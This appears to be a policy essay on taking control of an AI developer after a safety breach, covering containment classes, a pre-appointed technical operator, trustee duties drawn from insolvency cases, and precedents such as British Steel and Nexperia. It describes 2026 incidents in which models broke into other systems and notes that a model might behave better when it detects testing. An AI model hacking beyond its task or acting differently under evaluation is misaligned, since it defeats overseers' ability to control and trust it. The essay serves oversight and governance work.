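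He recommends different containment for accidents and for adversaries. In an accident, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow. For this he proposes circuit-breakers like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which trip at a preset limit and which people can reset quickly. An adversarial system works against attempts to stop it, so he proposes increasingly severe measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

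Gruetzemacher also divides incidents into three classes by how much disruption they would justify in response. The last column below applies his classes to a trustee.

| Class | What containment involves | What a trustee could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, affecting at most a single data centre, such as automatic cut-offs or isolating one system | Most of it, with the developer's staff |
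| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters, cloud regions or parts of a network | Only the part that the developer controls |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Almost nothing |

The 2026 incidents would probably fall into Class 0 or below the framework's threshold, because the companies regained control without outside force. Trusteeship is therefore an option only for the mildest cases. In a Class 1 incident, the government would need emergency powers over many companies at once, and owning one developer's assets would help little.

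Some of the framework's advice would still be useful to a trustee. If a circuit-breaker fails, the system should disconnect rather than continue. A system that restarts after an incident should first run in a "safe mode" for checks. Gruetzemacher also warns that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat brings back the original danger. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example of this. But the framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, and most of the failures in the 2026 incidents were failures to notice or understand what was happening.

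Developers had published little about their own plans before these incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025), which compares developers, found no public control plan at several of them. One company replied that it had emergency measures but had not published a formal plan. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that the industry's safety frameworks give no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Even if an unpublished plan is good, a trustee would be seeing it for the first time on the day of the takeover.

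In response to the incidents, OpenAI announced clearer rules in August on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is a good default when nobody knows what is happening, but the rule would not necessarily have stopped the test on 27 June, because staff knew the activity was real and misjudged its importance.

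### An operator appointed in advance

The best reply to these problems is that the trustee could hold the legal authority while a technical operator, appointed long before any safety breach, runs the model. The trustee of the dairy farm could hire a farmer in the same way, but there are no spare model operators to hire, so the law would have to provide for training them.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that supports dividing the work between the trustee and the operator. Technical control is the ability to monitor or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. A newly appointed trustee would have authority and independence but little information or time. The operator would supply the technical control and much of the information.

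AISI's incident is the closest example of what a prepared outsider can do. Within an hour of the alert on 28 July, AISI had ended every test run and isolated the machines involved. The models belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI did not need either developer's permission to act. According to OpenAI, AISI told the company about the problem on 3 August, six days after the alert.

AISI had several advantages that an operator at a large developer would lack. It controlled its own machines, was running a single exercise, and had no customers who would suffer if it stopped. It still missed the behaviour for up to three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed for these tests. Reviewing all the runs took further hours and days. The incident shows that an outsider can quickly stop a model in a system it already runs, which is much easier than taking over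 somebody else's.

A law would have to make the operator's position as much like AISI's as possible. The operator would need working access before any dispute, along with a current list of models, checkpoints, cloud accounts and internal uses. It should be able to stop a model without being able to copy the weights, so that its access does not create another route for theft. Engineers would have to be on duty at all hours, which takes about five people per post, or 15 for three posts. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost $15 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

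Practice would be just as important. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. A regulator could require a drill every three months. The operator would stop one model without warning the team that runs it, move its customers to a restricted service, and then restore the model. Inspectors would record how long each step took, which tasks broke, and whether any copy kept running. The results would give a future trustee more reliable evidence than the developer's assurances.

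The operator would also need written instructions about what it could do alone. It might be allowed to stop a hacking test or an experimental agent immediately, and to restrict the public service if the trustee or a judge could review the decision within a few hours. Restarting should take longer and need the trustee's approval, with advice from someone other than the people who want to restart. A rule like that would have applied at OpenAI on 7 July.

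This arrangement would not help with harm that nobody notices. An operator at Anthropic in January would have had to spot one bad run among a huge number of tests, which Anthropic itself did not do until August. The operator could watch more closely than the developer did, but would then need access to most of the company's research.

It would also be difficult to keep the operator both well informed and independent. Developers change their systems constantly, so the operator's engineers would have to work beside the developer's staff every day. After a few years, the engineers might share the staff's view of which alerts are normal. If the developer paid the operator directly, the developer could replace an operator that stopped too many experiments. This would be less likely if a levy on all developers funded the operator and a regulator chose it.

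Using one operator for every developer would save money and spread experience, but a single mistake could then affect all of them. Problems with Irregular's exercises led to incidents involving models from four competing companies. Separate operators would make a shared failure less likely, but there may not be enough qualified engineers outside the developers to staff them.

More capable models could defeat the whole arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations examined the Hugging Face incident and warned that stopping it does not ensure that people could control stronger systems. Drills on this year's models might therefore show very little about whether a trustee could control next year's.

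Even if the operator worked perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether a clinic's need for the service outweighed the risk to a stranger's computer network. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to make that choice. A regulator could make the choice without a trustee by issuing a suspension order, if the law required the operator to obey. A trustee might add little on the first day, but would matter more in the following weeks, when the developer wanted to restart and somebody without a stake in its research had to be able to refuse.

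## Whom the trustee serves, and how the trusteeship ends

Whether a trustee may refuse to restart a profitable model depends on whose interests the law requires the trustee to protect. A bankruptcy trustee raises money for creditors, whereas a safety trustee would protect the public and might have to withdraw or destroy the asset that brings in the money.

### Creditors against the public

Suppose an insolvent developer owes $6 billion and has $2 billion in cash. A trustee takes over after a court finds that the company hid evidence that its main model helps people attack water systems. The model earns $200 million a month after running costs, so 20 more months of sales would pay every creditor in full. But each month of sales carries a 0.5% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of harm.

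The expected harm to the public is $250 million a month, which is more than the model earns. At worst, the victims' claims would wipe out the $6 billion that the creditors hope to receive, so the creditors' expected loss is at most $30 million a month, against $200 million of extra income. A trustee who served only the creditors would therefore have good reason to keep selling, even though the chance of an attack over the 20 months is almost 10%.

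If the developer were solvent, its shareholders would lose the money instead, and the trustee would face the same choice. A long enough halt could also make the company insolvent, and its creditors would then stand to lose money too.

The simplest solution is to rank the trustee's duties. The first would be to bring the risk below a limit set by the regulator, and the second would be to do so in the way that preserved the most value. Without a limit, the trustee could never fulfill the first duty while a model was running, because switching it off would always be safer.

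### What courts decided about polluted land

Courts have faced a similar conflict when companies with polluted land became insolvent. The English Court of Appeal favoured the creditors. According to the judgment reported in Estates Gazette as *Official Receiver (as liquidator of Celtic Extraction Ltd and Bluestone Chemicals Ltd)*, Celtic had a landfill site near Swansea and debts of £232,975. Its only assets were £8,863 owed to it, most of which would go to its bank. Bluestone had a chemical treatment site in Wrexham that might have cost £300,000 to make safe. Both companies held waste licences that required them to look after the sites.

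In 1999 the court held that the liquidator could disclaim the licences, that is, give them up because they cost more than they were worth. Morritt LJ accepted that polluters should pay, but found nothing in European law to suggest that a polluter's unsecured creditors should pay when the polluter could not. He added that Parliament could prevent disclaimer with clear words. It had already done so for coal-mining licences, which do not count as an insolvent company's property and whose holders must provide security in advance. A law that licensed AI developers would need similar wording, or a liquidator might disclaim the licence along with its safety conditions.

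A Scottish appeal court reached the opposite result in 2013. The Scottish Coal Company had gone into liquidation owning open-cast mines that cost about £478,000 a month to keep within environmental rules (Combe and Rudd, 2018, *Abandonment of land and the Scottish Coal case*). Pinsent Masons (2013) reported that the liquidators expected to run out of money in 20 to 22 months without paying any creditors. In July a judge allowed them to abandon the land. The appeal court reversed his decision in December because Scots law gives owners no way to "transfer land into oblivion". The liquidators had to keep complying with the water licences, and the cost ranked ahead of the company's ordinary debts.

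The leading US case, *Midlantic* (1986), concerned Quanta Resources, which had accepted more than 470,000 gallons of waste oil contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. When its trustee abandoned the New York site, he removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, and New York then spent about $2.5 million on decontamination, according to the judgment published by Justia. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. It did not decide whether New York's costs ranked ahead of other debts.

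The dissenting judges thought that warning the authorities would normally be enough, since the authorities could guard the site themselves. The judges would have made an exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite left on a furnace in a school basement.

The Canadian case gave public duties the clearest priority. Redwater, an Alberta oil and gas company, had more than a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities when it went bankrupt in 2015. Its trustee wanted to sell the productive sites to pay creditors and disown the rest, which would have cost millions of dollars more to dismantle and restore than they were worth. The Supreme Court of Canada held by five to two that Redwater's estate still had to clean up the sites, according to the Court's plain-language summary, *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019). By then the trustee had sold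 or given up everything, so the proceeds had to go to the clean-up before any creditor got paid.

| Case | Could the trustee or liquidator walk away? | Did clean-up come before ordinary creditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Celtic Extraction (England, 1999) | Yes | No |
| Scottish Coal (Scotland, 2013) | No | Yes |
| Midlantic (United States, 1986) | Not in breach of a law against an identified hazard | The Court left this open |
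| Redwater (Canada, 2019) | No, the estate remained responsible | Yes |

The majority in Redwater reasoned that the clean-up was a duty to the public, not a debt. The law firm BLG (2019) called this part of the decision "highly problematic" under established insolvency principles. The criticism has merit, because a duty that costs $10 million to perform reduces what creditors receive by as much as a $10 million debt with priority would. But if a company could use bankruptcy to pass its safety duties on to the public, it would have less reason to spend money on them beforehand.

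Ranking greatly affects who pays. Suppose a developer has $1 billion left, owes $2 billion, and needs $400 million of work to make its models safe. The table assumes that the government pays for whatever the estate does not.

| Treatment of the safety work | Creditors receive | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee can disclaim it | $1 billion, or 50% of their claims | $400 million |
| It ranks equally with other debts | $833 million, or 42% | $233 million |
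| It comes first | $600 million, or 30% | Nothing |

Lenders would respond to the last of these rules. After Scottish Coal, Pinsent Masons expected that companies with large potential liabilities would have to give their creditors more security. An AI developer's lenders might also ask about its safety record before lending, which would be a useful side effect, though they might simply charge more interest.

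### How far a dangerous model resembles a polluted site

A developer's weights most closely resemble Quanta's sites in that both need guarding after they stop earning money. Quanta's trustee made two dangerous sites worse by dismissing the guards, and a trustee who dismissed a developer's security staff could leave the weights open to theft. The estate should pay for guarding the weights before anything else.

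A polluted site, however, usually costs more to clean up than it is worth, while a dangerous model may be the developer's most valuable asset. None of the four courts had to decide whether a trustee must give up a profitable business. In Redwater, money the trustee had already raised went to the clean-up. Withdrawing a model costs almost nothing in itself but cuts off future income, and creditors would probably resist that harder.

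The evidence also differs from that in *Midlantic*, where everybody knew that the oil was toxic and the tanks were leaking. The Court called its rule narrow, covering only laws against "imminent and identifiable harm" and not speculative future violations. A model that had already broken into another company's systems would fit that rule fairly well, but one that had only done something alarming in a laboratory test might not, so a statute would have to specify how much evidence was enough.

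Finally, an engineer can measure the PCBs in soil before and after a clean-up. There is no comparable measurement of how dangerous a model is, which makes it much harder to decide when the trustee's job is done.

### If the model does harm while the trustee is in charge

Few people would accept appointment as trustee if they were personally liable for harm the model caused. In Canada, according to the law firm McMillan, a trustee is not personally liable for an insolvent company's environmental liabilities, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Pinsent Masons read Scottish Coal as confirming that the liquidators' liability under the water rules was limited to the company's assets.

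Trustees cannot always count on such protection. *Lessons from Scotland* (Mamutse, 2020) describes the administration of Dawson International, the former parent of a knitwear manufacturer that had contaminated groundwater with a solvent. Consultants told the administrator that the groundwater treatment system no longer did appreciable good. But the Environment Agency told him that he had to keep it running indefinitely and would be personally liable if he didn't. A trustee who wanted to switch off an AI safeguard that seemed useless could get a similar warning.

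These cases mostly concern damage a company did before anyone took over, but a running model can do new harm as soon as the trustee takes charge. In the American bankruptcy case *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a fire at a bankrupt company's building spread to its neighbours while a court-appointed receiver was in charge. The Supreme Court held that victims of the receiver's negligence should be paid ahead of the older creditors, as part of the cost of running the estate. Applied to AI, the rule would give creditors a reason to want a careful trustee.

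A sensible arrangement would protect the trustee from liability for any honest decision, whether to stop the model or leave it running, because protecting only one choice would push the trustee towards it. Victims would claim first from the estate and then from a public fund. Insurance could cover smaller accidents and the trustee's legal costs, but the $50 billion attack in the example is two and a half times the most that Trout thought commercial insurers would cover for one company. The government would have to provide the indemnity for a catastrophe.

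Trustees can also protect themselves by asking a court for directions before they act. The Scottish Coal liquidators did this, and got one answer in July and the opposite answer in December. That is tolerable for a disused mine, but for a running model the court would need a judge available the same day, and the trustee would need protection for whatever they did in the meantime.

### Who pays the trustee

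Mamutse also describes the liquidation of Doonin Plant, a Scottish waste company that had about £600,000 left and faced a clean-up costing between £2.3 million and £3.7 million. The liquidators argued that if the clean-up were paid for before everything else, insolvency practitioners would refuse such appointments. In 2018 the court ordered that the clean-up be paid for before the ordinary creditors but after the liquidators' pay and expenses. It saw no real risk that a court would refuse such an order where liquidators needed it to get paid.

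The same order of payment would suit a safety trusteeship, with the cost of guarding the weights ranked alongside the trustee's pay. A solvent developer could afford both. If the estate ran out of money, the public fund would have to take over, because the danger would remain. A court should approve the trustee's fees whoever pays them, since a trustee paid by the month has a reason to delay declaring the model ready.

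### Finding neutral people with the skill

An insolvency official provides independence and can rely on others for expert knowledge of what is in the estate. Under the Insolvency Service's guidance *Dealing with controlled waste*, official receivers in England and Wales should preferably inspect hazardous waste with a waste professional and someone from the regulator.

It would be harder to find the equivalent of the waste professional for a frontier model. Most people who understand these models work for a developer, used to work for one, or may want to. A former employee of the company may still own shares in it, and a competitor's engineer could benefit from keeping the model shut down. Government testers have no shares in the company, but their government may be one of its customers or may want the model for its own security agencies.

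Few people are suitable for this role, even in ordinary insolvency. Blair Nimmo, for example, was a liquidator or administrator in the Scottish Coal, Dawson and Doonin cases, all within about five years.

Perfect neutrality is therefore unrealistic, and it may be better to separate the trustee's job from that of the technical advisers. The trustee could be an insolvency practitioner or a retired judge with no investments in AI. Technical advisers could have past ties if they disclosed them, sold their shares and agreed not to work for any developer for a year or two afterwards. They would need to be paid well for this. The trustee should also choose advisers whose biases differ. If a former employee of the developer and a former employee of its main competitor both think a safeguard is too weak, that is better evidence than either opinion alone.

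### Returning the model

English sequestration ends when the party purges its contempt. A trusteeship could end the same way, within days, if the safety breach had a definite remedy, such as filing a missing incident report.

That approach works badly when the problem is what the model might do. Someone then has to certify that the model is safe enough, and testing can support only a limited claim. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If customers' agents performed a million similar tasks a day, that would allow up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3 million clean tests. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model did not behave better because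 it detected that it was being tested.

A certificate should therefore cover one version of the model, with named safeguards and uses, and should expire. Outside testers whom the developer did not choose could provide the evidence. They might come from the verification organisations that the *FRONTIER Act* would license. The regulator or a court should make the decision, because how much risk the public ought to accept is not a technical question. The trustee will have spent months managing the safeguards that the testers are judging, and so should give evidence but not sign the certificate.

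The trusteeship also needs a time limit. Dawson's administration had gone on for more than five years when the administrator asked the court for help. The Environment Agency had not established whether it had a claim, and finding out could have taken several more years. A trusteeship could easily last as long if nobody was willing to call the AI model safe. The law could give the trustee 90 days at a time and require fresh evidence for each renewal. After a year, say, the regulator would have to propose to a court that the model be returned, sold or deleted.

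Most returned models would probably come with conditions. The developer might have to keep certain capabilities disabled, pay for an independent monitor, and leave the trustee with a key that could stop the model again. Conditions let the developer resume business before every doubt is settled, but they only work if somebody keeps checking that the developer meets them. The trustee should also keep a sealed copy of the model as it was at the takeover until the time for appeals has passed, in case the developer argues that the trustee's changes damaged it.

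### Selling it: Character.AI and Builder.ai

A sale can raise money for creditors and permanently remove the old management. But the model stays in use, and its safety then depends on the buyer. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, gives some idea of what a court controls in such a sale.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under Chapter 11, the existing management normally stays in charge. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026) mentions lawsuits alleging that the company's chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI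 Bankruptcy*, 2026). The draft sale contract nevertheless left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

The leading bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. It was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI picked its bid as the one to beat the next day, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The contract named no parent company or investors, but Character.AI later disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bid. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer offered $10 million and wanted a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent.

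In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the sale of the chats. The sale involved more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Constantin reports that the chats included conversations about self-harm and came with the company's risk scores for flagged users. The states objected that nothing would require the new owner to keep the company's privacy promises or to erase a user's chats on request. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money, but a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* let the company disclose certain information in a sale of its assets.

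Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, lists the brand, apps and AI models among the assets sold. User data would move with the platform, except the accounts and data of people under 18. This exclusion would meet one of the states' main objections but leave adults' chats in the sale. The sale still needed the court's approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

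The states could rely on more law about privacy than about safety. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy, and lets an independent ombudsman advise the court. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers, to a buyer led by one of the company's founders. The buyer had promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Bankruptcy law has no matching procedure for a dangerous model. The court can decide who gets the weights and on what terms, but nobody has to report on whether the buyer can run the model safely.

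A safety trustee would need that procedure, and the freedom to accept a lower bid from a safer buyer. There may be few such buyers. The companies best able to look after a frontier model are the developer's competitors, and selling to one of them would concentrate the industry further.

In the same auction, a Disney company won a perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. If a safety trustee sold a perpetual licence that included a copy of a dangerous model, the licensee could keep using that copy after the developer's copies were deleted. Any licence the trustee sold would therefore have to end if the regulator ordered deletion.

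The collapse of Builder.ai shows that control can also come too late. The start-up, which had promised to build apps with the help of AI, failed in May 2025 after a lender, Viola Credit, took $37 million from its accounts and left it with about $5 million. Amazon and Microsoft, which provided its cloud services, were among its largest creditors. A bankruptcy court can stop creditors from seizing assets after a case begins and can sometimes recover earlier payments. But if the accounts are already empty, a trustee cannot pay the engineers or the cloud bill while trying to recover the money. For a dangerous model, the order stopping lenders from taking cash would have to take effect at the same moment as the takeover.

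### Deleting it

Deletion is the right outcome when the model itself is dangerous, no available safeguard contains the danger, and keeping the weights under guard carries a serious risk of theft. It is the worst outcome for creditors, who would get nothing for an asset that might have sold for billions. Under the reasoning in Redwater, a duty to delete would not be a debt, so creditors could not insist that their claims take priority over it.

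A court should still hear them before it orders deletion, because they have a strong incentive to find an alternative. They might pay for better safeguards, or propose selling a restricted version of the model. If their proposal passes the tests a returned model would have to pass, there is no reason to destroy the original's value. If it fails, the trustee can delete the weights, but would then have to prove that no copies remain.

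### If the finding is overturned

If a court decides months later that there was no safety breach, a developer in the United States would probably argue that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner's compensation should cover any lasting loss of customers as well as rent for the plant. But governments do not usually have to compensate an owner for stopping a dangerous use of property, such as when an inspector closes an unsafe restaurant. The developer would therefore seem to have a stronger claim if the trustee ran the model, as the Army ran the laundry, than if the trustee switched it off.

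The sums could be large. Suppose a model earned $20 million a day in profit and was out of service for 60 days. The developer would lose $1.2 billion, and another $730 million if a tenth of its customers stayed away for the following year.

Getting the money could also take years. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Treasury's ban on dealing with Bank Mellat was unlawful. The bank then claimed about $4 billion in damages, and the two sides settled in 2019, nearly ten years after the ban. A start-up might not survive such a wait, so the public fund should make an early payment once a court overturns the finding and leave the rest to be settled later.

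Compensation ought to depend on the reason for the reversal. If the model was harmless, the developer should recover its proven losses. If the model was dangerous but the regulator missed a deadline, paying the developer for lost sales would reward it for a business it should not have been running. It could still recover its legal costs and compensation for any damage caused by the trustee's carelessness. The hardest case is a finding that was reasonable on the evidence at the time but later turned out to be wrong. Full compensation, subject to any limit on the public fund, seems fairest there because the public benefited from the precaution.

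The trustee should normally wait until the developer has used up its appeals before deleting or selling the model. Money would be poor compensation for a deleted model, since training another might take a year and the developer's competitors would have moved on by then. An innocent buyer would normally keep the model even if the developer won its appeal, as under the Scots rules on recall. If the weights are too dangerous to keep during the appeals, the court could set the model's value before the trustee destroys it, while the evidence of that value still exists.

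## Other ways to displace a developer's management

Sequestration acts on a company's property. Several other mechanisms change who runs the company but leave its property with it, so nobody has to transfer its contracts, licences or cloud accounts. Since 2025, the British and Dutch authorities have each displaced the management of a large manufacturer. Both takeovers are better evidence about running somebody else's business than the older sequestration cases.

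### Receivers and monitors

The receiver in the miners' strike held a fund, but a receiver can also manage a whole business. The English High Court can appoint one whenever it thinks that just and convenient. American federal courts have a similar power and sometimes use it within a day in urgent fraud cases. The receiver takes over the managers' powers, answers to the court and is normally paid from the business.

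California's prisons provide a precedent for replacing management for safety reasons. In 2005 Judge Thelton Henderson found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days because of poor medical care, which the state had promised in 2002 to fix. He appointed a receiver, who took over prison health care in April 2006 at the state's expense. The clinics stayed open with largely the same staff. Over time the receiver handed many of them back to the state, but the receivership continued in 2025. A receiver at an AI developer could also keep a model running or stop it, but would face the same first-day choices as a trustee.

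A monitor has much less power. After finding that Apple had conspired to fix the price of e-books, Judge Denise Cote appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich in 2013 to check the company's compliance training for two years. Apple objected to paying him $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives, but an appeals court let him continue within a narrow remit. A monitor gets access to people and documents, but the existing managers keep control of the company. A monitor might be enough after a developer has got its model back, but one who saw a model attacking another company could only report it.

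### Special administration

The United Kingdom has special administration regimes for companies that provide essential services, such as water, energy and railways. A court appoints the administrator at the request of a minister or regulator. As in ordinary administration, the company keeps its assets while the administrator runs it, but keeping the service going comes before paying creditors.

Unusually, the Water Industry Act 1991 lets a court put a solvent water company into special administration if it has broken one of its principal duties, or an enforcement order, so seriously that it should not keep its licence. British law therefore already allows a solvent company's managers to be replaced when the company breaches a public duty, and a safety law would need a similar trigger.

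The energy supplier Bulb is an example of such a regime in practice, although it was used there because of insolvency. Bulb had about 1.5 million customers when it entered special administration in November 2021. The government initially made about £1.7 billion available, and the administrators bought energy and kept supplying customers for 13 months, until Octopus Energy took over the business.

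A water company's special administrator must keep the supply running, which is sensible because the danger to the public is that the supply will stop. The same duty at an AI developer would require the administrator to keep a dangerous model in service. A statute could avoid this by defining the essential service narrowly, as guarding the weights and serving a short list of customers such as hospitals, with a safer model if necessary.

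### Bank resolution

Bank regulators replace managers faster than anyone else. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March 2023. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC acquired all the powers of the bank's directors, officers and shareholders. By Monday it had moved the business into a temporary bank with a new chief executive, and customers could use their accounts. The FDIC sold most of the business two weeks later.

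The FDIC also needed the bank's employees, so it offered them 45 days' work at one and a half times their salaries. Shareholders and some creditors bore the first losses. A fund that banks pay into covered the rest, and the government later charged larger banks extra to refill it.

Large banks also have to write resolution plans, known as living wills, which describe how the authorities could break them up without causing a wider collapse. The plans identify the bank's critical services, the systems and people those services depend on, and the contracts that must stay in force. A living will for an AI developer could contain the lists of models, keys, suppliers and internal uses that a trustee would need, and name the technical operator appointed in advance.

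But banks are easier to take over than AI developers in two respects. Regulators have had practice, since they keep examiners inside the largest banks all year and have closed hundreds of smaller ones. Most of a bank's business also stops over the weekend, while AI agents keep working, so the FDIC had about 72 hours between the closure and the Monday opening when little was happening at the bank.

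### British Steel: acting in the company's name

The British government took over British Steel without involving a court. The Chinese group Jingye had owned the company since 2020. British Steel's Scunthorpe site has the country's last two working blast furnaces, which are costly and complicated to restart if they cool too far. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026), Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. In March 2025, Jingye turned down £500 million towards converting to electric furnaces and started a consultation on closing the blast furnaces. On 31 March, officials learned that orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted.

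Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed emergency legislation the same day. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) compares the legislation to the law Parliament passed in 2008 to nationalise the bank Northern Rock.

The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister give written directions to a steel company and its directors if the minister thinks that the company's assets in England may go out of use and that the public interest requires their use to continue. The directions can include requirements to appoint officers, sign contracts and make payments. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the assets in safe use. The law then treats the minister's act as the company's own. The minister can enter the site by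 force and require anyone who deals with the assets to help.

Several of these powers would solve problems for a trustee of an AI developer. The law would treat an instruction from the minister to a cloud provider as coming from the provider's own customer, and the provider would commit an offence if it refused reasonable help without an excuse. The Act also protects people who comply from being sued for doing so. However, the minister can use the powers only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the assets, so an AI version would need a power to stop their use.

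The takeover was quick, partly because officials had considered emergency legislation the previous October. The National Audit Office records that officials and their advisers from the accountancy firm EY reached Scunthorpe on the Saturday evening. They barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. By Monday the company had an interim chief executive, and raw materials arrived at the port on Tuesday. Supplies still ran low. On 25 April the site was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and the next ship came on 30 April.

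British Steel's workforce stayed after the takeover. The company had 3,683 permanent employees on the day of the takeover and 4,052 at the end of January 2026, and some people who had left came back. The government's site team had only 10 roles. A committee of outside experts, led by a former Scunthorpe site director, supported the new managers. Production still fell short of the plan almost every week, partly because of old equipment and unplanned stoppages.

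Spending was harder to control. By the end of January the government had spent £377 million, including £359 million to fund the company, about £1.2 million a day. The Act makes the company and its corporate group liable to repay what the government spends when it acts in the company's place, but the National Audit Office doubted that British Steel could repay the funding. By 18 June 2026 the funding had reached £555 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026).

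A minister had promised in April 2025 to repeal the Act as quickly as possible. Instead, a second law received royal assent on 15 July 2026, and the government took ownership of British Steel the next day. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister explained that the transfer had to happen outside working hours, before Parliament had seen the regulations, to keep operations going. The government planned to appoint an independent valuer in the autumn, and the minister said compensation "could be nil". Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that Jingye called the government's offer "virtually zero" and began consultations under an investment treaty. In September the Public Accounts Committee found that the government had no credible plan for making the company cover its own costs.

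Like a running model, a blast furnace cannot be left unattended while new managers learn the job. But the furnace in Scunthorpe could not be moved, the government took over to keep it running, and the existing workers had skills that the government needed and few other employers wanted. None of this would be true of a developer whose model had just broken into another company's systems.

### Nexperia: putting the shares in independent hands

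Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to stop Nexperia from moving assets or changing its management without permission.

The next day, senior executives of Nexperia went to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist company court in Amsterdam. They were worried about Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive, who also controlled Wingtech. Among other things, Nexperia had ordered $200 million of silicon wafers from a Shanghai factory of Zhang's when it needed at most $80 million. The court suspended Zhang the same day. Within a week it had appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an independent custodian. Wingtech kept its economic interest in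 the company but lost its votes.

The court needed only well-founded reasons to doubt that the company was following a sound policy, not a finding that anybody had broken the law, and it could order a full investigation later. In such cases, the company normally pays the appointed officials. One advantage of using this procedure with an AI developer would be that insiders could start it, since they would probably know about a concealed danger before any regulator did.

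The effect on supply was severe. Nexperia sent about 70% of the chips it made in Europe to Dongguan, in southern China, for testing and packaging. On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from there. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, where local managers no longer accepted instructions from the Netherlands. China relaxed its ban in November and the Dutch minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

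More than a year later, the company is still divided. The court-appointed officials say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries and has in effect separated them from the group (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. It is also suing Wingtech, Zhang and others for $2 billion over what it calls a competing supply chain (Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court has separately granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the European Union (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

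On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to let the officials look for investors. It also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan. One demanded an end to the Dutch court's investigation, and the other demanded all of Nexperia's shares without payment if it continued. By Wingtech's account, most breaches carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, with a maximum of €300 million. That maximum is about a sixth of the damages Nexperia is claiming.

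Wingtech intends to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). A court in Dongguan had frozen CNY 2.14 billion of Nexperia's assets in August. Evertiq also reports that Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials wanted it to keep the Chinese companies and become a minority shareholder in the rest, which it called expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or currently seeking to divide the company. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia at risk from export controls in several countries.

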